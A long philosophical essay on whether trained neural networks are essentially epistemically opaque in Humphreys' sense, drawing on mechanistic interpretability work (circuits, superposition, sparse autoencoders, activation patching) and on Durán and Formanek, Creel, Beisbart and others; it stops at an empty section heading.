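# Essential epistemic opacity and whether the mechanisms of neural networks can be made transparent

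## Why a network whose every number is known can still be obscure

Paul Humphreys introduced the notion of epistemic opacity into the philosophy of science to describe computer simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element that matters for justifying or understanding its result. It is essentially opaque if the person cannot know all these elements, given the kind of knower they are. Philosophers have since applied the idea to artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. Meanwhile, AI researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability have been analysing trained networks to find the internal parts and interactions that produce their behaviour, and they report success in some cases. Whether these successes count against essential opacity depends on what a network is and what researchers find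 inside it.

### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its input, such as an image or a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers. The smallest working unit is the neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. With ReLU, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias has an activation of 2 for the inputs 3 and 4, and 0 for the inputs 1 and 4. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Once the network is trained, its weights stay the same, while its activations change with the input.

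A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the network's weights. It starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and measures the error with a formula called the loss function. It then uses backpropagation (the chain rule of calculus, applied layer by layer) to work out which way each weight should move to make the loss smaller, moves each weight a little that way, and repeats the cycle many times. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes the aim as finding the function f that minimises the expected loss, E[L(f(X), Y)], over inputs X and correct outputs Y from the training data. This formula covers only inputs and outputs and places no condition on the steps between them.

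### Inside a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the equations, and the central one is short. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table, and every layer then updates that vector by addition:

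new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Because the layers only add, the vector at any depth is the sum of the original entry and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing.

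Attention heads move information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes three short vectors: the query, the key and the value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. A final matrix converts the mixture into a vector of the right length, which the head adds to the running sum. The queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while the values and the final matrix determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, so a researcher can study one without the other.

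Each layer has several heads working in parallel, followed by a feed-forward layer that processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward layer contains neurons of the kind described above, typically four times as many as the running sum has dimensions. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into probabilities. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

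### The recipe and the result

All of this is public, and most of it fits in a textbook chapter. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, therefore distinguish the training procedure from the trained network. People wrote the procedure and understand it, and students in a first machine-learning course often have to program backpropagation themselves. The trained network is harder to understand, and a case from mathematics shows why.

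In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer spent more than a month checking 1,834 graphs. The proof is not surveyable, meaning that no human could check every step in the time available. But the program followed a method they had devised, and at any moment they could in principle have said which graph it was on and how far the check had got. Suppose instead that a mathematician trains a network on graphs with known answers until it sorts new ones without a mistake, then runs it on the same 1,834. The mathematician might still be able to say which graph the network is processing, but nobody would know how the network evaluates it, since nobody gave it a method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) describes the same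 situation among developers, who need to design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Duede grants that a trained network is "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, since anyone with the file can look up any weight and repeat any calculation. But the numbers lack an interpretation. In a linear regression of house prices, each coefficient belongs to a named quantity such as floor area, so a reader can see at once what it does. In a neural network, the weight between neuron 212 of one layer and neuron 87 of the next also has an exact value, but neither neuron stands for a named quantity, and there may be billions of such weights.

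Following the philosopher Kathleen Creel, Duede goes further and holds that nobody can know which algorithm a deep network runs, because the algorithm developed autonomously during training. Nobody has the algorithm at the outset because nobody wrote it, but it does not follow that nobody could work it out afterwards. Anatomists found out how the heart's valves work, even though nobody designed the heart.

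### Features, circuits and superposition

An obvious first step is to ask what each neuron responds to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports on thousands of hours of this work, much of it on an image classifier called InceptionV1. Its basic unit is the feature, a property that the network represents in its activations. Curves are one example. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. When the researchers generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated a picture, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation took over. They also set weights by hand, following their account of the mechanism, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. They concede that the original neurons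 might rarely fire for something else too.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for the thing represented (a curve) and for whatever inside the network represents it (a neuron, or a pattern across many neurons). Philosophers call these the content and the vehicle. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a *human-interpretable* property of the input, so anything a network represented that matched no human concept would not count as a feature. Because features in this sense are understandable by definition, the fact that they are understandable is not evidence that networks are.

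Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, a neuron in one of InceptionV1's later layers responds to cars. Its connections to features in earlier layers make it fire when there are wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part. Other researchers have since widened the term to include circuits whose nodes are whole attention heads or feed-forward layers. In this wider use, a circuit is any subset of a network's components and connections that someone claims carries out a particular task.

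In the layer after the car neuron, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and it makes single neurons hard to interpret. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the one weight between them stands for 25 different connections between meanings.

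Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, in directions at right angles. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

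Five features can be stored in two dimensions as directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, the reading is 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along each of the two farther ones. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31, so only the true feature remains. But if two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, the reading is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent feature between them. Overlapping storage is therefore useful only if features seldom occur at the same time.

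Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, though they added that neurons in large language models seem rarely to match one clean feature. Sharkey and colleagues still consider it an open question whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful.

Researchers who accept the hypothesis can try to separate the overlapping directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer neural network trained on the activations of the network under study. Its first layer maps an activation vector to a much larger set of units, and its second layer reconstructs the vector from those units. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few units active at once. Each unit ends up with its own direction, which researchers hope represents a single feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Towards Monosemanticity*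 to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The reconstructions are inexact, and using them in place of the original activations can make a large model's predictions much worse. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test that replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million units. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

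### Switching parts off and swapping them

An explanation of a circuit in terms of wheels and windows can be persuasive but wrong, so researchers test the proposed circuit by interfering with it. In ablation, they switch off a component by replacing its activation with something uninformative, then let the rest of the calculation continue. If the behaviour collapses, it depended on that component. If nothing changes, the component may be idle, or another component may be able to do the same work.

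The result depends partly on what replaces the component's activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but the network may never have produced a zero at that spot during training, so a breakdown could reflect the unfamiliar value rather than the missing contribution. The component's average activation is a milder substitute, but it can also be a value the component never produces. Rai and colleagues repeat an example of a component whose activations all lie on a circle, so that their average is the centre, where no activation falls. Many researchers therefore substitute the activation that the same component produced on another real input.

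Activation patching makes this kind of substitution a more precise experiment. A researcher runs the model on the prompts "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is" and saves the activations, then reruns the Italy prompt with one component's activation replaced by the one saved from the France run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries something that distinguishes the two countries. The usual measure is the model's raw score for Paris minus its raw score for Rome. If this margin is 4 in the France run and −4 in the Italy run, and patching a single attention head raises the Italy run's margin to 2, the head has restored three quarters of the difference. Copying from the Italy run into the France run instead tests whether the France run's original answer depends on the head. Path patching, a finer version, changes only what one component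 passes to one other component.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. The answer to both prompts here is a city, so, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, the experiment doesn't show how the model comes to answer with a city rather than some other kind of thing. A circuit found by patching always depends on which prompts were contrasted. In the same review, Sharkey and colleagues criticize researchers in the field for commonly treating hypotheses about components as conclusions.

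### Refutation or relocation

Do the circuits researchers have recovered refute the claim that neural networks are essentially opaque, or do they only move the opacity elsewhere?

The case for refutation is that essential opacity is a claim about what people cannot know, so a trained network whose algorithm someone has recovered and checked would be a counterexample to any version of the claim that covers all trained networks. Olah and colleagues do not discuss Humphreys, but their report seems to support this case: "You can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights." They also suggest that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. If so, large models would take more work to understand than small ones but would still be knowable in principle.

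Someone who favours relocation can accept every one of those circuits and still object that they belong to small networks, or to narrow slices of larger ones, and that the rest of a large model remains as obscure as before. To analyse more of a model, researchers rely on automated searches and on sparse autoencoders, which are themselves trained networks. Sharkey and colleagues, who do not take up the philosophical question, note that a sparse autoencoder typically has more parameters than the layer it decomposes. A person who accepts a circuit because such a tool returned it is then relying on a second process whose steps they have not checked either.

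## Humphreys' definitions and Durán and Formanek's reading of them

The exact wording of the claim of essential opacity determines whether a recovered circuit could refute it. That wording comes from a dispute about simulation. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that computer simulations "raise few if any new philosophical problems". Humphreys (2009) replied in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* with four problems he considered new, the first being essential epistemic opacity.

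### The two definitions

Each definition relates a process to a knower, a "cognitive agent" X. Slightly reworded, they are:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to X at time t if and only if, at t, X fails to know at least one of its epistemically relevant elements.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know every one of those elements.

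Humphreys used only the weaker term in his 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*. He added the stronger one in 2009 because he had come to think the distinction was useful.

The stronger definition requires only that X cannot know all of the elements, so X may still be able to know any one of them. Anyone who can multiply can check any single multiplication in a network's run, but the run may still be essentially opaque because there are too many multiplications to check. So a researcher who explains one component of a network, however well, has not yet produced a counterexample.

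Both definitions are relative to a knower, so the statement "this network is opaque" is incomplete until someone adds to whom. The weaker one is also relative to a time. A proof that is opaque to a student in October may be clear to them by December. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro, 2024) explains that weak opacity depends on what the agent currently knows, while essential opacity depends only on the agent's capacities and limits, which San Pedro assumes do not change. An essentially opaque process therefore remains opaque to that agent however long they study it.

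Only processes can be opaque in this sense. Humphreys insists that code becomes a simulation only when a machine runs it, and San Pedro concludes that equations and algorithms are not in themselves opaque, though running them may be. For a neural network, the obvious process to consider is a run on a particular input. But people who call a whole language model opaque usually mean whatever it does across all the inputs it might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible inputs of just ten tokens.

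The loosest part of both definitions is "epistemically relevant". Humphreys gives no general criterion for it and says in a footnote that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. In his example, one reader of a mathematical proof needs a certain step as part of the justification, while another finds it trivial enough to leave out. He also mentions, but does not settle, the old question of whether someone using a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it before trusting the display. A process therefore has no list of relevant elements that holds for everyone.

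### The anthropocentric predicament

Humphreys uses the definitions to support a larger thesis, that computational science pushes humans away from the centre of the search for knowledge. Philosophers from Locke to Quine had treated science as something humans do with their own faculties. He argues that machines are now the better authority in a growing number of fields. This creates what he calls the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. Human abilities would no longer matter in a fully automated science, but Humphreys limits his argument to the present arrangement, in which machines do part of the work and people still have to make sense of it.

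Scientists have always understood the world through representations suited to human minds, such as equations and diagrams, but a simulation must also suit the computer. According to Humphreys, the computations in most simulations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. He compares this to large research teams, in which no single member understands the whole project, but thinks the opacity of computations has very different sources.

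Humphreys illustrates the difficulty with a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg. Weinberg imagines knowing everything about water molecules and having a computer that could follow each molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how you would ever recognise vorticity, turbulence, entropy or temperature in it. Humphreys adds that scientists already have these concepts for water from other theories, but that in some simulations a large-scale pattern appears for which nobody has a concept yet.

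A reader with unlimited patience could go through every line of the tape and still not find the turbulence. It is unclear whether Humphreys' definitions count this as opacity. If the turbulence is a relevant element of the process, the process is opaque to this reader. If only the individual steps are relevant, the process is transparent, even though the reader still does not understand what the water is doing. Neural networks raise the same difficulty. A complete printout of InceptionV1's activations would include those of its curve detectors, but would not label them as curve detectors.

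### Checking a network by hand

People calculate far too slowly to check a large neural network's computation by hand. Suppose a person checks how a network processes a single token by redoing one multiplication for each parameter, at one multiplication a second. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so working without rest would take about four years for a network with 124 million parameters and about 5,500 years for one with 175 billion. At eight hours a day, it would take about 12 years and more than 16,000 years. The true figures are higher because this count leaves out the additions and the comparisons between queries and keys.

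By this measure, one person could just about work through the smaller network's processing of one token, but not the larger network's. A million people could share the larger network's work. If they had a record of every activation, they could all start at once, each redoing 175,000 multiplications and comparing the results with the record, and they would finish in about two days. A text of a thousand tokens would take them five and a half years. Each person would know only a millionth of the process, but Humphreys' "no group" is still too strong for a single token unless knowing a process requires one person to know all of it.

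The person who spent four years on the smaller network would have checked the equivalent of Weinberg's tape line by line. They would know that the network had made no arithmetical mistake, but probably not why it ranked Paris above Rome. Interpretability researchers hope to find concepts that make such a record both intelligible and much shorter.

### From relevant elements to steps of a justification

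Humphreys offers no detailed analysis of "know" or "impossible". Durán and Formanek (2018) supply one in *Grounds for Trust*, motivated by a sceptical worry. Mathematicians have finite minds, yet they prove statements about infinitely many numbers, which nobody can check one at a time. They do this with methods such as mathematical induction, and in the early twentieth century they argued over what justified those methods. Durán and Formanek raise an analogous question about what entitles a scientist to believe the result of a computer simulation, which also takes more steps than anyone can follow.

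Durán and Formanek rebuild Humphreys' weaker definition by replacing its terms one at a time, starting with "epistemically relevant elements". They argue that a mere chain of causes and effects has no such elements, so a process that has them must be something more, and they propose to treat it as a justification. A justification in their sense is an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion. It may be informal, and the conclusion need not follow with certainty. The relevant elements of the process are then the steps of the argument.

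This substitution fits simulations better than neural networks. When a program computes a planet's orbit from Newton's laws, each step follows from equations that someone had reason to believe, so the run resembles an argument that the planet will be in a certain place. Someone who checked every multiplication in a language model would have surveyed a complete justification for the claim that the model produces "Paris" when given a certain text, but perhaps no justification for the claim that Paris is the capital of France, since the multiplications are not obviously an argument for it.

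Durán and Formanek avoid replacing "know" with a full definition of knowledge, because philosophers do not agree on one. Instead they identify two ways X can fail to know the steps. X may lack access to them, for example because the machine generates and discards them too fast or because X's memory is too small. Or X may have access to every step but be unable to check them all against a set of rules.

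Durán and Formanek describe the checking of a justification using surveyability, a notion from the philosophy of mathematics that Thomas Tymoczko had discussed in 1981. They define a justification as surveyable if and only if it is finite in length and checkable in finite time. This alone excludes very little, since a check lasting 5,500 years is finite. Most of the restriction comes from their addition that the exact amount of finitude depends on the agent, so for a human being "finite" has to mean short enough to fit into a lifetime.

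### One failure or two

Their finished definition has an awkward "and" in it. A process is opaque, they write, when X "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of the justification. Read literally, X must fail in both ways. Four cases show why the choice matters:

| Process | Access to the steps | Surveyable for a human | Opaque if X must fail both ways | Opaque if one failure is enough |
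|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run of a ten-line program with published code | yes | yes | no | no |
| A run of a ten-line program that a company keeps secret | no | yes | no | yes |
| One token's pass through a 175-billion-parameter network with published weights | yes | no | no | yes |
| The same pass when the company keeps the weights secret | no | no | yes | yes |

Read literally, the weaker definition makes a process opaque only if X has no access to the relevant elements and is also unable to survey them, which has the form "(not access) and (not survey)". A company could then make an enormous network's run transparent just by publishing the weights. Durán and Formanek cannot want this result, because they remark that even an agent with full access to every step would in most cases probably be unable to check them all. Their version of essential opacity also counts against the literal reading.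 It requires that it be impossible for X to have access to the relevant elements *and* be able to survey them. This has the form "not (access and survey)", which is true as soon as one of the two is missing.

If the two definitions differed in this way, the pass in the third row would be essentially opaque but not opaque. Since essential opacity is supposed to be the stronger property, the sensible reading is that one failure is enough under both definitions. When a network's weights and activations are open to inspection, access is not an obstacle, so the network's opacity depends only on surveyability.

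### What "impossible" rules out

Epistemologists usually mean logical possibility when they call something possible, so anything free of contradiction counts. On that reading, hardly any computation would be essentially opaque. No human could live long enough to multiply for 5,500 years, but the idea of someone doing so contains no contradiction.

Durán and Formanek therefore look for something narrower. Metaphysical possibility would concern what X could do given X's essence, and philosophers have disagreed about essences since Aristotle. Someone would have to stipulate what belongs to human nature, and that stipulation would determine which processes were opaque. Physical possibility seems more solid, but it requires choosing a physical theory, since Newton's physics permits things that relativity forbids. A reviewer objected that what is physically possible does not depend on which theory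 people adopt. Durán and Formanek agreed but answered that people can find out what is physically possible only by using some theory.

Durán and Formanek settle on what they call a common-sense reading of essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque if no human can justify its relevant elements, given that humans act in finite time and space with finite mental capacities. "Essential" here means beyond humans as they are, not beyond every possible knower, and it doesn't refer to a hidden essence of the process.

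Durán and Formanek place the notion on the practical side of Humphreys' divide between what is possible in principle and what is possible in practice. He draws it because philosophers often abstract from time and cost, which he thinks philosophers of simulation should not do. A weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for prediction. But in a later passage that Durán and Formanek quote, he treats human limits as permanent, comparing them to the inability to see atoms. He says humans cannot, even in principle, have unbounded memory or arbitrarily fast minds.

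This reading leaves the boundary of essential opacity vague. A human could complete the four-year check but not the 5,500-year one, and Durán and Formanek name no point between them at which opacity becomes essential. They also do not say what equipment the human may use. Someone with pencil and paper can follow longer arguments than someone without, though both have the same nature.

Writers on AI now also use "opacity" more loosely. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes it as an inability to survey the steps from a known input to a desirable output in time for the person who has to decide. He sets aside whether the cause lies in physical reality or in a judgment that checking would cost too much. By this standard, a process that takes a week to check is opaque to a doctor who must act tonight, but it is not essentially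 opaque in Durán and Formanek's sense, because a person could complete the check.

Durán and Formanek accept that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. They answer the sceptic with computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can justify belief in its result even if nobody can survey the process.

### Steps that a knower may leave out

Humphreys concedes that one reader may need a trivial proof step that another can skip. If what X already knows can shorten the list of relevant elements, the length of a justification depends on X as well as on the process. Durán and Formanek concede the same thing with the example of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits and returns a sum digit and a carry digit, so that 1 and 1 give sum 0 and carry 1. They write that someone who already knows how it works may take its result as justified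 and treat everything inside it as a single step. They add that a person who knows the basic circuitry of a processor could write a "hello world" program in machine code and justify every step of its execution, so the run would not be opaque to that person.

The same allowance could greatly shorten the check for a neural network. If someone could divide the 175 billion multiplications into blocks of a thousand and treat each block as one step, the check would take five and a half years instead of 5,500. With blocks of a million, it would take two days.

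The half-adder example depends on repetition, however. A processor contains many copies of the same few small circuits, so understanding one copy is enough to understand them all. Training gives each neuron its own weights, and nothing guarantees that the same designs recur. Some do, such as the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, which are variations on one pattern at different orientations, so understanding one gives a person a good start on the others. But if most blocks in a large network were unlike each other, someone would have to analyse each one before treating it as a single step, and that analysis would take up the years saved in the final check.

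Humphreys makes a further concession in his reply to Frigg and Reiss, who had imagined that mathematicians might one day introduce a new class of functions to solve equations that now require a computer. They claimed that this would not change how the model relates to the world. Humphreys answers that it would, because an analytic solution (a formula that gives the result directly) would remove the opacity of the relation between the model and its application. He adds that the computer methods would remain philosophically interesting, just as Ptolemy's apparatus for computing planetary orbits still is.

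This is hard to reconcile with his own stronger definition. New mathematics does not change human nature, so if it can remove the opacity, it was always possible for humans to know the relevant elements, and the opacity was never essential. On this view, nobody could call a process essentially opaque without first ruling out an undiscovered, shorter way to reach the result.

Humphreys could reply that the formula is a different process, so the long numerical calculation would stay as opaque as before and scientists would simply stop needing it. This reply would preserve his definition, but someone who thinks that circuits only relocate opacity could make a similar argument. A short algorithm that gives the same answers as a network may also be a different process, and understanding it would then not make the network's own run less opaque. To answer this argument, a researcher has to show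 that the network itself carries out the algorithm, which is why tests such as ablation and patching matter to the philosophical question.

### Newman's objection from software engineering

All of this assumes that computations are opaque because of their size and speed. Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues instead that simulation software is opaque because its builders failed to follow good engineering practice, which is to divide a program into components with clean boundaries so that people can understand, test and correct each one separately. He admits that nobody can check every possible path through a large program from beginning to end, but argues that nobody needs to if the software is well built.

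Newman's main example is climate modelling. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg had claimed that when a complex climate model fails to match the data, nobody can trace the failure to a particular part, so scientists must accept or reject the model as a whole. They considered this unavoidable. Newman attributes it to poor engineering, which commonly produces components that interfere with each other, improvised code that nobody fully understands, and old features that later teams can't remove. He cites a study of a large, long-lived software system. In that system, defects that involved more than one component took over 20 times as many changes to correct as defects within a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive from one release to the next. More broadly, he argues that treating opaque computers as superior authorities is self-defeating.

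Durán and Formanek find the concern reasonable but reply that good engineering also creates opacity. Programmers deliberately hide the details of one component from people working on another. Unlike the details that scientists neglect in ordinary idealisation, these remain essential to the machine at a lower level. A person who works only at the higher level cannot relate the program to what physically happens in the machine.

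The reply conflicts with the half-adder example. If a person who understands a component may treat it as one step, then hiding the component's details does no harm as long as the person can open it and check. Hidden details make a program opaque at a given time to someone who has not looked, but they don't make it essentially opaque.

A better answer to Newman starts from the number of possible paths through a program. In *Can we trust Big Data?*, Symons and Alvarado (2016) argue that the many conditional branches in modern software seriously limit the usual statistical methods of finding errors. They draw on earlier work by Symons and Jack Horner on what the two call the path complexity catastrophe. A program with 70 independent two-way branches has 2<sup>70</sup> possible paths, and a machine that tested a billion of them every second would need about 37,000 years. Newman would point out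 that if the program consists of seven separate components with ten branches each, 7 × 2<sup>10</sup> tests, or 7,168, are enough, but this calculation applies only if the components really are separate.

In a trained network, nobody has made the parts separate, and superposition can give one neuron several unrelated functions. By Newman's standards, a neural network is very bad software. His argument is still useful because it implies that size alone does not make a process unsurveyable. Researchers can investigate whether the parts of a finished network have clean boundaries, even though no engineer designed them.

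### San Pedro's degrees of opacity

San Pedro complains that philosophers mostly treat opacity as a yes-or-no property. He argues that it comes in degrees, since a process may be less opaque to an agent after a month of study, less opaque to an expert than to a beginner, or more opaque than another process to the same person. He adds that an agent can reduce the opacity of an essentially opaque process only down to a threshold set by the agent's nature. Beisbart (2021), who finds problems in Humphreys' account, also wants to compare methods by their opacity, and proposes to understand opacity as resistance to epistemic access.

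San Pedro's test case is a pendulum. Its angle θ from the vertical obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L the pendulum's length. San Pedro says that standard analytic methods cannot solve this equation, so a computer has to work out the motion numerically, and the process is opaque. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Replacing one with the other gives an equation that students solve by hand:

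θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t),

where θ₀ is the angle from which the pendulum starts. An expert has turned an opaque process into one that San Pedro considers fully transparent, and he infers that computer simulations are not *necessarily* opaque.

He anticipates the objection that the formula is no longer a computer simulation, and answers that this depends on how broadly one uses the term "simulation". If it covers the whole practice of choosing a model, simplifying it, calculating and displaying the results, the simplified version still qualifies. He also sees little practical difference between solving an equation numerically and computing the values of a cosine, since both produce a table of numbers.

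The example supports him less than he suggests. At 5 degrees, θ exceeds sin θ by about 0.1 per cent, but at 60 degrees by about 21 per cent. The expert has therefore made only small swings transparent. San Pedro acknowledges something similar when he notes that such approximations can make a model more uncertain, so scientists may have to trade transparency against accuracy. Similarly, a circuit that explains a network's behaviour on a narrow set of prompts can leave its behaviour on other prompts opaque.

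Large swings also have an exact solution, in terms of elliptic functions. These functions were new in the nineteenth century, much like the new class of functions that Frigg and Reiss imagined. A physicist who knows them can treat the general pendulum as solved, while a student who knows only sines and cosines has to use the computer. So even the line between analytic and numerical solutions depends partly on what the person already knows.

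San Pedro raises one more doubt about his own argument. The expert's knowledge may itself be opaque, in which case the simplification has not removed the opacity, only "shifted it around". He suspects that this opacity would be of the weaker kind, because it does not seem to depend on the agent's nature. If so, the simplification still helps, because it replaces an obstacle that nobody could overcome with one that study can remove. When opacity moves from a network to the tools that researchers use to analyse it, it likewise matters whether a person could come to know the relevant elements of those tools.

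### Alvarado's opacity without a limited knower

Humphreys attributes essential opacity to the nature of the knower, and other philosophers have pointed to missing skills or careless practice. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from the agent's limitations nor responds to changes in them, so those limitations cannot explain it. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) draws a related distinction between an objective side of opacity, on which a deep network is more opaque than a set of hand-written rules, and a side that varies with the person. It places Humphreys' definition on the side that varies with the person.

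A program with too many paths to check might be an agent-neutral case. A program with 300 independent branches has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> paths, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Neither a human nor any computer that anyone might build could check them all, so the limit is not specific to the human mind.

A defender of Humphreys can answer that his definitions only state when a process is opaque to someone. They do not rule out that it is opaque to everyone, or that the best explanation lies in the process. This is formally correct, and the 300-branch program satisfies the stronger definition for humans and for every other finite agent. Alvarado's objection has more force against the diagnosis that accompanies the definitions. If a process is opaque because of its structure, only a differently structured process will help, since a faster or more knowledgeable agent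 would face the same opacity. For neural networks, this would favour changing how developers build them over waiting for better analysts.

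## What an explanation must achieve to remove opacity

Recovering a circuit explains something about a neural network, but whether it makes the network less opaque depends on what made the network opaque. Philosophers disagree about that, so they may also disagree about whether a given explanation reduces opacity.

### Algorithm, code and run

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* divides transparency into three kinds. *Functional transparency* means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, or the high-level rules that lead from input to output. *Structural transparency* means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* means knowing what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. Creel considers only obstacles that remain for skilled people with full access, which excludes company secrecy and lack of training.

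A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal the fault. In another of Creel's examples, cosmologists implemented the same model in two standard software packages. They knew the algorithm but not everything about how the code realised it, and they discovered coding errors only when they compared the results.

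Suppose a language model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris". Functional transparency would mean knowing the procedure that produced this answer, for example whether the model retrieved information about France or merely continued a common phrase. Structural transparency would mean knowing which attention heads and feed-forward layers carry out each step of the procedure, and how their weights do so. Run transparency would require knowing the activations from this particular run, the exact tokens, and the hardware used.

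Programmers usually start with an algorithm, write the code and then run it. With a trained network, the algorithm is the hardest of these to get and the record of the run is the easiest, because a developer can save every activation. Creel observes that tracing every neuron's response to an image would still not show how much each neuron contributed to the classification. A map of the components would not help much either, because there are so many of them and each is tiny and simple.

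Humphreys described computations as too fast to follow, but Creel replies that speed is no obstacle if a person can read the log afterwards. Humphreys also suggested that a person could make a process transparent by stepping through it from input to output. Creel objects that the path a person traces may be unrepresentative, such as one that immediately fails with an error message. Nobody can trace the paths for all possible inputs, so a person needs to know how the parts of the system work together. By this standard, explaining how a language model handles one prompt does not make the model transparent.

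### Why checking every step is not enough

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. Neither Humphreys' definition nor Durán and Formanek's would count the simulation as opaque to her. Yet she may know that a variable v exceeds 1 at some step, and that one step earlier v exceeded 0.8 and two other variables exceeded 0.1, without grasping that the earlier values are the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. Beisbart concludes that both definitions are too narrow because they leave out understanding.

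Beisbart also objects to Humphreys' "relevant elements". If the elements are large, such as the model's complete state at one time, they are few and a scientist can know them. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, the simulation is not opaque by Humphreys' definition. Durán and Formanek's definition avoids this dilemma because no human can check the whole computation by hand, however it is divided. But Beisbart thinks their definition only restates a familiar problem. Engineers already know that they cannot confirm by hand that a program solves its equations correctly, so they test it on problems with known solutions.

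Beisbart proposes instead that an application of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. These are scientists who have set up the method and just applied it for the first time. A method is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are.

His example is HadCM3, a British climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. He thinks knowing why is fairly easy, because a scientist can point to the model's equations and starting conditions, and to the evidence that the program solves the equations well enough. Understanding why is much harder, because it requires working out how the outcome would change if the assumptions did. A scientist who fully understood the prediction could say what would follow from a different treatment of clouds, or which changes would reduce the predicted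 rise to 0.32 metres.

Nobody wrote down equations for language for a trained network to solve, so at first the only available description of the network is its arithmetic. Beisbart considers explanations at that level too complicated for anyone to know.

A neural network is easier to study than a climate model in one respect, because it can be rerun much faster. Beisbart considers the objection that scientists can answer what-if questions by running the simulation again, and replies partly that this takes too much computing time. He cites a low-resolution version of HadCM3 that needed about four hours of processor time per simulated month, or about 200 days per simulated century. A language model responds to an altered prompt in seconds. But rerunning a system is not enough to understand it, since anyone with access to a chatbot can do that without knowing how it works. A better standard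 is whether an explanation lets a person predict the effect of a change *before* making it. Researchers can then test the prediction by altering the network.

Beisbart defines opacity by how difficult a system is to understand at the outset, so nothing that interpretability researchers achieve could refute a claim that a network is opaque in his sense. He avoids defining opacity as the impossibility of understanding, because nobody could then overcome it. If anything, the thousands of hours that Olah and colleagues reported would confirm that networks like InceptionV1 were opaque.

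### How a network computes and how it came to do so

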